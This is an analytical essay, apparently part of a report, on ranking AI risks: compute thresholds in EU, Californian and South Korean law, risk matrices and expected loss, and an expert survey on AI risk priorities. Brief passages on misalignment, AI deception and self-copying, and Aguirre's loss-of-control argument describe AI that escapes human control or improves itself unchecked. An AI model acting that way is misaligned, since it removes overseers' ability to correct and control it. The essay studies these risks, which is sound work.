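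No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Governments disagree about whether new rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty. The general laws of war already apply to these weapons, but they contain no risk tiers comparable to the EU's.

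### California and South Korea

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies only to developers of very large models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, it took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's Attorney General enforces it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A "frontier model" must be designed for generality of output, be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes any later fine-tuning. The definition excludes specialised systems, however dangerous they are.

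All frontier developers must publish a report on each model, including its intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it at least once a year. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a smaller company's model can be just as capable, but it is a better measure of which companies can afford the extra work. A committee of the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" before it became law.

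SB 53 also sets a fairly low threshold for catastrophe. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). A large industrial accident could cause that much harm, but the definition does not cover industrial control systems because they are not frontier models. ZwillGen (2025) reports that legislators in other US states have considered bills on high-risk uses such as mental health treatment and automated decision-making. American states may therefore end up regulating models and uses through separate laws.

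South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates AI systems both by their use and by the computation used to train them. It defines "high-impact" AI by use, in fields such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring and loan screening. A separate article imposes safety duties on developers of AI systems trained with very large amounts of computation, which the government's implementing decree sets at 10^26 FLOP or more. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Like the EU, South Korea excludes AI that serves only defence or national security. The Act does not rank high-impact uses against large models.

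### How well compute works as a criterion

The main attraction of training compute is that a developer can calculate it in advance. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below those in California and South Korea. With 70 billion parameters and the same data, the total is about 6.3 × 10^24, below all three. No test of dangerous capabilities can produce a result for a model that does not yet exist. The EU takes advantage of this by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will meet it, as Hannes Snellman's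 *Art. 52 AI Act* sets out.

However, the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. If language models improved at the yearly rate that Aguirre cited for image recognition, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 would have taken about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP two years later, and a model with that capability would no longer reach the EU threshold. Developers also use more compute for training, so many models above the threshold are no longer among the most advanced. GPT-4 is over the threshold by Aguirre's estimate, but it is far behind the best models of late 2026.

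Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. Keeping it there is partly justified because it only creates a presumption. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold. But both processes require someone to examine what the model can do, and a simple numerical threshold was supposed to reduce that work.

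The EU's total includes the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, but not the extra computation a model uses after deployment when it works on a problem for longer. Two models with the same total can therefore perform very differently if one has an hour for each question and the other has a second.

Lowering the compute threshold would not bring small specialised models under the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules, because those rules cover only general-purpose models. A model for designing proteins may need comparatively little training compute, and if it isn't general-purpose, the Commission can't designate it as having systemic risk. Annex III doesn't include biological design in its list of high-risk uses. Recital 25 also excludes models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research, so a laboratory tool of this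 kind could fall outside the Act altogether.

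## How are severity, likelihood and exposure combined into one order?

Legislators can leave two risk classes unranked, but ranking system types in a single order requires a rule for combining severity, likelihood and exposure. Several rules are in common use, and two analysts who agree on every figure can put the same systems in opposite orders if they use different rules.

### Expected loss and percentiles

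Expected loss is the average yearly loss over a very long run of years. An analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by the loss it would cause, and adds up the results:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ.

Exposure is a multiplier. If N identical systems are in use, and each has a probability p of causing a loss L, the expected loss for the whole class is N × p × L.

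In an invented example, System A is a specialised controller in a chemical plant, with a 10% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. System B is a general-purpose model with a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. Neither can cause any other loss. The expected yearly loss is $10 million for A and $100 million for B, so B ranks first.

A plant's insurer might care more about how bad a bad year could be, and look at the loss at a chosen percentile. Banks call this value at risk. At the 99th percentile it is

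the smallest x for which P(loss ≤ x) ≥ 0.99.

System A loses $100 million one year in ten, so its loss at the 99th percentile is $100 million. System B loses nothing in 99.99% of years, so its loss at the 99th percentile is zero. A therefore ranks first.

That zero would stay the same if B's rare accident cost a thousand times as much, because a percentile does not depend on the size of losses beyond the cut-off. Averaging the losses in the worst 1% of years includes that accident and puts B first again.

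The order changes again if 1,000 controllers are in use but only one model. The controllers' combined expected loss is then $10 billion a year, a hundred times B's, though 11 controllers are enough to exceed B's loss.

| Measure | A | B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss, one of each | $10 million | $100 million | B |
| Loss at the 99th percentile, one of each | $100 million | $0 | A |
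| Average loss in the worst 1% of years, one of each | $100 million | $10 billion | B |
| Expected yearly loss, 1,000 of A and one of B | $10 billion | $100 million | A |

The class's expected loss is $10 billion whether the controllers fail independently or together, but its loss at the 99th percentile differs. If they fail independently, that loss is about $12 billion. If they all contain the same faulty part and fail in the same year, which engineers call a common-mode failure, it is $100 billion. An analyst who used only expected loss would miss this difference.

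*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) recommends a method that keeps more of the information: estimate plausible ranges for each input, simulate many possible outcomes, and draw a loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability of exceeding each size of loss. For a single controller, the curve stays at 10% until it drops to zero at $100 million. For the model, it stays at 0.01% up to $1 trillion. Expected loss is the area under the curve, and the 99th-percentile loss is the size of loss at which the curve first falls to 1% or below. The two measures can disagree here because the curves cross. If one system's curve were higher at every size of loss, neither measure could rank that system below the other.

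In practice, B's 0.01% would be little better than a guess. If the true figure were 0.001%, the two systems would have the same expected loss, which is one reason to give ranges instead of point estimates.

### Risk matrices

Most organisations use something simpler, a table with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. The Business Services Organisation (2026), which serves Northern Ireland's health system, publishes a typical one. Staff score consequence from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), then multiply:

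risk score = consequence × likelihood.

A score of 1 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. A rare catastrophe and a negligible event that is almost certain to happen both score 5.

The result depends heavily on where the bands begin and end. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel on risk matrices in the oil industry. In one of their illustrations, any loss above $20 million is "catastrophic" and scores 6, so a $20 million loss and a $50 billion one count as equally severe. A probability of 10 to 20% scores 4, so the invented controller scores 6 × 4 = 24. If the lowest probability band, 1% or less, scores 1, the general-purpose model scores 6 × 1 = 6. The controller therefore scores four times as high as the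 model, although its expected loss is only a tenth as large.

Bands that grow tenfold at each step reduce this distortion if the analyst adds the scores, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In powers of ten, A's probability is −1 and its loss in dollars is 8, so its score is −1 + 8 = 7. B's score is −4 + 12 = 8, which correctly places it one step higher, at ten times the risk. The International Maritime Organization's guidelines use an additive index of this kind, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. The ministry notes that the risk can still vary by a factor of 100 within a single cell.

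### Cox's analysis

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox is the best-known critic of these tables. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both spills would arguably count as "frequent", but the first machine gets a medium rating because an ounce is a negligible spill, while the second gets a high one. Over a week, however, the first machine spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

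A matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse events tend to be the rarer ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's demonstration, which uses a table with two rows and two columns. An event is low-risk if both its frequency and its severity are low, medium-risk if one is high, and high-risk if both are. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, the boundary between low and high is 0.5, and every event lies on the line

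frequency = 0.75 − severity.

An event with severity 0.4 then has frequency 0.35, so its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, but the matrix rates it low-risk. An event with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15 and a risk of only 0.09, but the matrix rates it medium-risk. Whenever two events on this line get different ratings, the matrix puts them in the wrong order, so following it is worse than tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

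This matters for comparing AI systems because the usual comparison is between fairly frequent, limited losses from specialised systems and very rare, enormous losses from general-purpose models. Cox warned about this mixture in a passage quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018).

Better colouring can't fully solve the problem. Cox set out three modest requirements for a matrix with green, yellow and red cells. Every event in a red cell should have a higher risk than every event in a green one. A small rise in both likelihood and severity should not take an event straight from green to red. As far as a grid allows, events of equal risk at the two extremes should get the same colour. According to Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a matrix that meets these requirements must have only green cells in its lowest row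 and leftmost column, and no red cells in the row and column next to them.

This is because the lowest row extends down to zero likelihood and the leftmost column down to zero severity, so every cell in them includes events with almost no risk. With equal bands and a severity scale that ends at $1 trillion, both invented systems are green under the theorem, so the matrix can't rank them. The model's accident is so unlikely that it falls in the lowest row, and the controller's $100 million is small enough to fall in the leftmost column.

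Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in real data, using estimates for 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The matrix still put the categories in the right order, but the risks within its "low" category differed by a factor of about 1,000. The researchers got a reversal only after adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. So the flaw is real, but a negative correlation doesn't guarantee it.

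### Matrices for triage

Defenders of matrices usually say they are for triage. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using one early in a project as a "coarse sift", to decide which safety issues need detailed analysis first. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep matrices, because filling one in gets staff to discuss what could go wrong, but they want the results to inform decisions rather than drive them.

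Cox didn't accept that matrices necessarily do even this much good, since a negative correlation between likelihood and severity can mislead people about which problems deserve attention. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could find no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix was not always easier to understand than plain text. Labels that grew in proportion to the real scale, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, helped.

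The triage defence is reasonable for a list of faults in one power station, but it offers little support for ranking AI system types. According to the ministry's guidance, matrices compare issues within one system, and the same matrix may not give comparable results for two systems if they differ in how many people they expose or how heavily people use them. The ministry also warns against relying on a matrix alone for high-consequence issues.

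Analysts can even change the order by dividing one accident into several, which the ministry calls "accident splitting", because each then appears less risky. A single entry for "general-purpose model causes a catastrophe" might rank first, while separate entries for cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control might each rank below the plant controller.

### Weighted scores and the highest criterion

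A weighted score can include more than two criteria. The analyst scores each system on every criterion, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

The choice of weights can change which of two systems ranks higher in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles. The Waymo car is one level above Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools on autonomy and efficacy, and one level below it on generality. With equal weights, the car scores 3.5 and the language model 3.25. If generality counts for half and the other three properties share the rest equally, the language model scores about 3.17 and the car 3. The car ranks higher whenever autonomy and efficacy together weigh more than generality, but the profiles give no basis for deciding whether they should.

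The arithmetic is also questionable. Krisper objects that such scores are ordinal. They rank things, but the gap between 2 and 3 need not equal the gap between 3 and 4, so adding or multiplying them treats labels as measurements. Car engineers applying the safety standard ISO 26262, for example, add ranks for the severity of a hazard, the driver's exposure to it and the driver's ability to control it, and the total determines how strict the development process must be. "Exposure" there means how often or for how long a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Krisper notes that measuring exposure by duration instead of frequency can change the score entirely, and that moving a borderline case from the strictest level to the one below can halve the development effort.

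*On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) points out that simple linear scores can outperform intuition, but only if people check the predictions against what happens. Credit scores meet this condition because lenders see who repays. A score for general-purpose models can't be checked this way because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare it with.

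A highest-criterion rule, like the one Toh and Jain use for their access tiers, classes a system by its largest score on any criterion, so it needs no weights. If severity is one of the criteria, a potential trillion-dollar loss puts system B in the top class however unlikely the loss is. Assessors still make a value judgement when they choose where the top level begins on each scale. An assessor who sets it at $50 million puts A and B in the same class, while one who sets it at $1 billion may put them in different classes.

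### Harms without a common unit

The losses above are all in dollars, but AI systems can also kill people or help a government suppress its opponents. The UK Ministry of Defence says a single matrix can cover different kinds of harm if analysts can express them in common units, such as money. Using money means putting a price on each harm, and the prices chosen can determine the order.

Suppose system C causes an average of five deaths and $10 million in damage each year, while system D causes one death and $60 million in damage. If the analyst values preventing a death at $10 million, the totals are $60 million for C and $70 million for D, so D ranks first. At $15 million per death, the totals are $85 million and $75 million, so C ranks first. The order changes at $12.5 million per death, although the harm each system does stays the same.

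Some definitions of catastrophe imply such a price without stating it. If the two thresholds in California's SB 53, 50 casualties and $1 billion in property damage, are equally bad, one casualty is worth $20 million. Another possible definition is more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society. On the same assumption, it implies $100,000 per death. Anyone who uses such thresholds to rank systems treats them as prices, though the people who wrote them may not have intended that.

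Many people also object to counting all deaths equally. The US National Academies note that a single summary measure can dissatisfy people who believe certain individuals deserve special protection. Someone might give more weight to the death of a child, or of a bystander who had no say in whether to use the system.

Loss of political freedom is even harder to price. Freedom has no market value, and counting the people affected doesn't help much, since mild censorship of a billion people and the imprisonment of a million dissidents are very different wrongs. Losing freedom can also remove the courts, elections and newspapers through which people would normally correct a mistake. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites earlier work that distinguishes harms by 11 properties, including whether they are reversible, tangible and quantifiable,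 and two harms can differ on all 11.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, order harms by scale and by whether humanity could recover. Their "catastrophic" level covers harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, such as pandemics, mass unemployment and authoritarian surveillance. They place a permanent totalitarian regime one level higher, with human extinction. This is a defensible way to sort very different harms, but it doesn't determine whether surveillance of 800 million people is worse than a pandemic that kills 50 million. Any weighting that did so would express a moral view that people with the same evidence could reasonably reject.

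### Deliberative ranking

One response is to have people make these judgements openly, using the same information. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) developed a procedure for this in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*. Experts define the risks and choose the attributes that matter, then describe each risk on a standardised summary sheet. Groups of ordinary people or officials study the sheets and rank the risks. The team tested the method on 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school.

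In the companion study, *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) had 218 risk managers rank the school's risks in two ways. The managers ranked each risk as a whole, and they also said how important each attribute was, from which the researchers calculated a second ranking. The two rankings were reasonably consistent, and different people's rankings were similar even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of high-variance risks. This is a bad sign for AI, where the most disputed risks combine an uncertain probability with a huge range of possible losses.

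Russell Lundberg's 2013 dissertation, published by RAND, found a similar result for national security. He asked members of the public to rank ten hazards, and they put pandemic influenza first and cyberattacks last. They disagreed most about toxic chemical accidents and terrorist nuclear detonations; one group ranked nuclear detonations first and another ranked them sixth. The participants were not a representative sample, so the study is weak evidence of what Americans in general fear, but it is better evidence that discussion does not remove disagreement about rare disasters.

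Experts also influence the outcome before anyone votes. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, point out that grouping hazards into categories requires value choices that can affect the ranking. For AI, the organisers would have to decide whether "general-purpose AI" gets one sheet or separate ones for chat assistants, coding agents and targeting tools. One sheet would combine all the harms, while separate sheets would show how much the uses differ.

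Lundberg argues that priorities should depend on which policies reduce risk most for a given cost, so even a ranking that everyone accepts doesn't determine where to spend money. If spending $1 million a year halved one controller's chance of failure, it might save $5 million in expected losses. If the same sum cut the general-purpose model's chance of disaster by 1%, it might save $1 million. The money would then be better spent on the controller, even though the model's expected loss is ten times as large.

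## What do expert surveys say about the order?

There is no record of AI catastrophes to count, so researchers ask experts for their judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The results rank harms and give a probability of catastrophe for each, but they do not rank system types, although some of them look at first as if they do.

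### How the study worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. About 45% worked at universities and only 4% at the companies that build the most advanced models. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

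The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 documented risks into groups. The 24 range from discrimination and scams to governance failure and AI pursuing its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The severity scale covers ten areas of harm.

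| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

A risk's mean severity is the average level, weighted by probability. Suppose an expert puts 20 points on catastrophic, 30 on severe, 30 on substantial, 15 on minor and 5 on negligible. The mean is

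(5 × 20 + 4 × 30 + 3 × 30 + 2 × 15 + 1 × 5) / 100 = 3.45,

which is close to the panel's average for the worst risks.

Experts did this exercise for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no measures against AI risks beyond those they already take. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### The five most severe risks

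The table gives the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, weapons design, hacking or copying itself, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. The mitigated figure for false information comes from the trade publication PPC Land, and the other figures come from Saeri and colleagues.

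| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 [95% interval] | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0, 21.6] | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1, 27.5] | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1, 24.8] | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9, 18.1] | 7% |

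Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk-governance frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable.

The order within the top five is weakly supported. First and fifth differ by only 0.05 of a point in mean severity, and all five probability intervals include both 17% and 18%. The researchers calculated those intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the experts at random many times and taking the average each time. The intervals therefore indicate how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how much the experts disagreed or how far the whole panel might be from the truth.

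The order also depends on whether risks are ranked by mean severity or by probability of catastrophe. False information is in the top five by mean severity, but AI misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals, is not, even though experts gave it about a 17% probability of catastrophe. Mean severity also includes harm short of catastrophe, so a risk that is almost certain to cause substantial or severe damage can rank above one that is more likely to be catastrophic.

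The order changed again when all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may worry about things the severity scale does not fully capture, or may find risks outside their own field more striking.

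### What mitigation changes

Mitigation lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had a probability of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

The largest falls were among the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a high figure may have more room to fall. The last reason can't fully explain the pattern. Competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, while environmental harm started at almost the same level, 17% according to PPC Land, and fell only to 12%. However, different experts rated the two risks, and they may have imagined different policies because the researchers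 deliberately kept the description of the mitigation scenario short.

### Why this is not a ranking of system types

The weapons category is the clearest obstacle to ranking system types. It includes malware written with AI, lethal autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons developed with AI's help. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it ranges from national programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing off-the-shelf tools. Two experts could both put the probability of catastrophe at 21%, with one attributing 18 points to attacks aided by language models and 3 to autonomous weapons, and the other doing the reverse. Their answers in the study would be identical, but they would rank the two types of system in opposite orders.

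The dangerous capabilities category is an imperfect proxy for general-purpose AI. Few narrow systems can both persuade people and write malware, but the category overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues say that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. Such an AI could be a specialised biological design tool.

Other risks near the top concern the behaviour of people and organisations rather than the properties of any AI system. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes study co-author Peter Slattery, who calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Competition could lead a company to release an unsafe chatbot, or an army to field an unsafe drone. Power centralisation depends mainly on who owns AI and what they do with it.

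Experts also judged how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, and rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable overall. Vulnerability here means how much a sector depends on or interacts with AI, and how badly it would suffer if something went wrong, so the ratings don't show which type of system would cause the harm. They are easy to misread as evidence that specialised systems are the most dangerous, because people worry about trading algorithms and autonomous weapons in these sectors.

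Criminals can use a general-purpose model to clone a customer's voice and empty an account, which harms the finance sector without involving any specialised financial AI. Experts rated finance as highly vulnerable to fraud, and also to security vulnerabilities and failures of AI systems. For national security, their main worries were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and Burnham reports that these worries include the use of AI by hostile actors. An army can be highly vulnerable to other people's AI even if its own is safe. But an autonomous weapon that worked as its owner intended might do most of its harm to civilians on the other side, and a rating of the owner's vulnerability would not include that harm.

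The results give no separate rating for infrastructure, which is split between two broader sectors. The definitions on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* page put utilities in the same sector as shops, warehouses and transport, so a power grid and a clothing shop get the same rating. Telecommunications and data processing are in the information sector.

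### General-purpose and specialised developers

The study comes closest to comparing the two types of AI in its ratings of people and organisations. Experts rated seven kinds of actor, including developers of general-purpose AI and developers of specialised AI, on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it.

Experts rated developers of general-purpose and specialised AI as similarly vulnerable, with both typically receiving median ratings of 3 to 4 out of 5, between moderately and highly vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues attribute this to liability, reputational damage and regulatory action, so the rating concerns harm to the company, not harm from its product. Experts agreed least about the middle of the scale. They reached consensus on only 14% of the pairings of actor and risk with a median of "moderately vulnerable", compared with 81% of those with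 a median of "extremely vulnerable".

Experts gave general-purpose developers the highest responsibility ratings, with medians of 4 to 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 for most of them. Saeri and colleagues do not put specialised developers in this leading group, although some experts did. One rated both kinds of developer as primarily responsible because both decide how a model is designed. Another, writing about weapons and cyberattacks, put specialised developers above general-purpose ones where the specialised systems enable autonomy, robotics, hacking or biological and chemical work.

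The responsibility rating combines three things: how far an actor ought to lead, how capable it is of addressing the risk, and how much it contributes to the harm. Only the last has much to do with how dangerous the actor's systems are, so the rating is not a good measure of danger. A general-purpose developer might score 5 because a single fix to its model would protect thousands of products, even if each product was fairly safe. Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument for acting early in the supply chain, since one model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development. That is some evidence that general-purpose AI could cause a broad range of harms, but it is little evidence of how severe they are compared with those of an autonomous weapon.

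It is also unclear which specialised developers the experts had in mind. The survey defined them as creators of "specialized AI systems for specific applications/industries" but gave no examples. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Developer (Specialized AI)* page lists companies in radiology, credit underwriting and predictive maintenance, but no weapons makers. The initiative's *AI Developer (General-Purpose AI)* page lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An expert might give very different answers when comparing OpenAI with a radiology company than with a manufacturer of armed drones. A company that builds a loan-screening tool on someone else's language model would probably count as a specialised developer too, although its product is general-purpose AI under Bengio's definition.

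### What the probabilities mean

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as averages of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. An average can also obscure disagreement. For example, the average for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, would be the same if 78 experts in 100 put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and the other 22 put it at 80%. The researchers report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

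The word "catastrophic" also covers very different events. The researchers warn that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The financial threshold may be easier to reach than it sounds. At least one expert interpreted it as $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and argued that AI scams had already passed it. Another calculated that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion in a year without work, and noted that this could happen in a future that was good overall. So a 20% probability of catastrophe may have meant mostly ordinary losses adding up over time to some experts, while others were thinking of a pandemic.

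Widely used general-purpose models could exceed a cumulative threshold through millions of small frauds, whereas a grid controller would probably exceed it only through a single enormous failure.

Nor can anyone combine the 24 probabilities into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

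But the risks are not independent. A single engineered pandemic could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and could also result from a race between companies. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, the overall chance would be no higher than that of the most likely one, about 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

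### Why forecasting tournaments give lower figures

Participants in a forecasting tournament estimate the probability of defined events, often with rewards for accuracy or for persuading others. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with two such tournaments, where estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the upper figure.

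Much of the gap comes from how each group defined a catastrophe, so both sets of estimates could be right. The tournament threshold that Saeri and colleagues cite was 800 million deaths, about a tenth of the world's population. The threshold in their own Delphi study was 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. An attack that killed 50 million people, or a large enough financial loss that killed nobody, would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the tournament.

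The choice of respondents probably explains some of the rest. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, and acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and respondents rated only the risks they knew best. However, superforecasters' success at predicting elections or oil prices is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting unprecedented disasters.

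Saeri and colleagues consider their averages broadly consistent, within an order of magnitude, with estimates on forecasting platforms, and cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is a loose standard, because a tenfold difference would turn 21.5% into about 2%, which could easily move a risk from the top of a list to the bottom. Neither the tournament figures nor the Metaculus question separates language models from trading algorithms or weapons. Saeri and colleagues say that earlier surveys mostly assessed AI as a whole, and that few compared one AI risk with another.

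### What a survey of system types would have to ask

A useful survey would have to describe specific systems, such as an armed drone that selects its own targets and a general-purpose agent with a million users. It would also have to specify the exposure, state whether experts should judge one system or the whole class, and ask about single disasters separately from total losses. The Delphi method could then be quite informative, because experts would see whether they disagreed about the technology, how people would use it, or the value of what might be lost.

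The estimates in an expert survey would not all be equally trustworthy. Researchers could check forecasts of trading losses or driverless-car crashes within a year or two and give more weight to experts who did well, but forecasts of rare catastrophes would be as hard to check as the scores discussed earlier. A ranking that combined both kinds of forecast would look more precise than it was.

Choosing the raters would be just as difficult. If military experts rated only weapons and machine-learning researchers rated only language models, a difference between the two scores might mean only that one group was more pessimistic. Having everyone rate everything would remove that problem, but many people would be rating systems they had never seen. A compromise would be for each group to rate its own systems and a few shared ones, such as self-driving cars. Researchers could then compare the groups'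 scores on the shared systems and adjust for the difference.

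## Is a general system more dangerous than a specialised one?

Nobody has run such a survey yet, so the common view that general-purpose AI is more dangerous rests on argument and on evidence from a few fields. Some of the best evidence comes from biology, because researchers there have studied language models alongside specialised tools.

### Why generality might be dangerous

A general-purpose model can be misused in many ways. Someone who wanted to defraud pensioners, break into a company's network and spread false rumours across a town would once have needed different software and skills for each, but a single language model can help with all three. This range also makes misuse harder to prevent, because the developer has to guess what hundreds of millions of people might ask the model to do, whereas the maker of a chess program has almost no misuse to foresee.

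Wide reach makes an AI system more dangerous. So does shared use, because when thousands of companies build on the same model, a single flaw can appear in all their products. Both risks also apply to specialised systems. Search engines and social media feeds use narrow AI to rank what billions of people see, and a specialised component can spread a fault just as widely if a whole industry buys it from one supplier.

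Aguirre thinks loss of control, by contrast, would take a system that combined generality with autonomy and intelligence. An AI system learns to achieve a goal without anyone telling it how, so its developers can't reliably predict what it will do, and they can't find out by inspecting the billions of numbers inside it. A narrow system's unexpected behaviour is mostly limited to one field. A system that was superhuman in nearly every field could work hundreds of times faster than people and, Aguirre argues, would have every incentive to improve itself further unless somebody specifically prevented it. People would then be trying to control a system they couldn't understand or predict.

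He adds that many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved the alignment problem, which is how to get advanced AI to reliably do what people want. A handful of companies could still run much of the economy with obedient AI, and states might still go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

Aguirre does not object to generality on its own. He wants developers to build "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three properties, and he thinks people can govern its risks as they govern those of other powerful technologies. A chat assistant that knows a great deal but takes no actions could qualify. His argument therefore supports putting highly capable, autonomous general agents at the top of a ranking, but gives much weaker support for putting an ordinary chatbot above an armed drone.

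### Narrow expertise, access and deployment

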